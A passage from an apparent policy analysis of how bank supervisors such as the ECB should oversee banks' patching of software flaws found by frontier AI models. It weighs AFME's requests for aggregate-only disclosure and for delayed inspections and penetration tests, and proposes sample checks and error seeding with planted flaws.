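The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks, wants supervisors to receive even less detail. In *Frontier AI* (2026), a letter to the ECB dated 26 May, AFME asked supervisors to limit their requests to aggregate information. It was also telling policymakers that firms should be able to patch a flaw before disclosing anything about it, even to a regulator. The concern is reasonable, because a list of unpatched flaws at a hundred banks would be valuable to any attacker. AFME also asked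 for more assurance about the security of the ECB's own systems. But supervisors can't check aggregate figures without seeing some of the cases behind them.

One solution is for the bank to keep the details and let the supervisor inspect a sample. The bank would log every finding, including those it dismissed. The supervisor would pick some at random, and the bank would reproduce them on its own premises, using the old version of the software if it had already fixed the flaw. This would show whether the reported flaws were real and whether the bank had good reasons for dismissing others. It would not reveal flaws the bank had missed.

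To estimate how many flaws a bank has missed, the supervisor could give every bank the same programs with 20 planted flaws and ask each to search them with its usual model, harness and budget. If a bank found 16 of the 20, its search would catch about 80% of flaws of that kind. If the same search had found 40 real flaws in the bank's own software, the total would be about 40 / 0.8 = 50, leaving ten undiscovered. Software engineers call this method error seeding.

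The estimate is rough because it is based on only 20 planted flaws. The bank's true success rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%, which puts the number of undiscovered flaws between about 2 and 31. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, which would make the estimate too low. But the method lets a supervisor who can't use the model compare banks and detect a bad harness. Banks without access to the model could do the same tasks with an open-weight model, which would show the supervisor how much the restricted model adds on software that matters to banks.

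A third party with access could also test several banks using one harness and one budget. DORA already allows pooled penetration tests involving a shared technology supplier, although the ECB plans to use them only in exceptional cases and only if the supplier is willing. A shared tester would save money and make the results comparable, but it would also hold the secrets of many banks. If its harness missed a type of flaw at one bank, it would probably miss it at all of them, so the supervisor should still give the tester planted flaws to find.

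### Fewer examinations

Supervisors postponed some of their own checks while they were trying to learn more about banks' defences. According to Noonan and colleagues, the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some cyber examinations of the largest American banks in May. Unnamed sources said the pause would give banks time to strengthen their systems while banks and regulators tested the new models. They also said that examiners were still in contact with the banks and that a delay did not mean less oversight.

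Six days after that report, AFME asked the ECB to delay on-site inspections and upcoming threat-led penetration tests, and to cancel that year's IT risk questionnaire. It also asked supervisors to accept more service downtime so that banks could install patches.

The ECB agreed to part of this. In her July letter, Buch moved the questionnaire deadline from September 2026 to February 2027. She said the ECB would consider changes to inspections and other reviews case by case, including delays to older repair work outside the priority areas. She did not announce a delay to penetration tests.

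The case for relief is that a bank's best security specialists have to deal with both the supervisor and the flaws. AFME argued that inspections and tests compete directly for their time. Jamie Dimon, JPMorganChase's chief executive, said in May that the bank had hundreds of people working full-time on the problem, and smaller banks can't spare nearly that many. An inspector may also learn little from a system the bank is about to replace, and a test attack on live systems during a rush of patches could cause an outage.

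However, a supervisor that can't test the attacker's model needs to know more about the defences. A delay also helps the worst-run banks most, because they have the most to hide. Other evidence may not fill the gap, since banks write their own action plans and want to show supervisors only aggregate data on flaws. AFME asked the ECB to tell banks about the relief privately, to avoid undermining public confidence. If the ECB did that, outsiders could not judge whether it had conceded too much.

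Whether to delay supervisory work should depend on what the supervisor would lose. The ECB loses little by moving the questionnaire five months, because the answers are mostly self-reported, and particularly as it received action plans in the meantime. Inspections are more valuable because inspectors can find weaknesses that a bank has missed or played down. The ECB was right to decide case by case whether to delay inspections, and it should be least willing to do so at banks with serious unresolved problems.

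AFME's case is weakest for penetration tests. These tests provide some of the best evidence of performance, and during the 12 weeks of attacks only a small control team knows about them, while the blue team works as normal. The larger demands on staff come before and after the attacks. A supervisor could therefore give a bank more time for its reports without postponing the attacks. If a bank can't cope with a full test, the supervisor could temporarily substitute a short exercise run from inside the network and set a date for the full test. It could also make any relief conditional on monthly patch records, which a bank that manages its repairs properly should already have.
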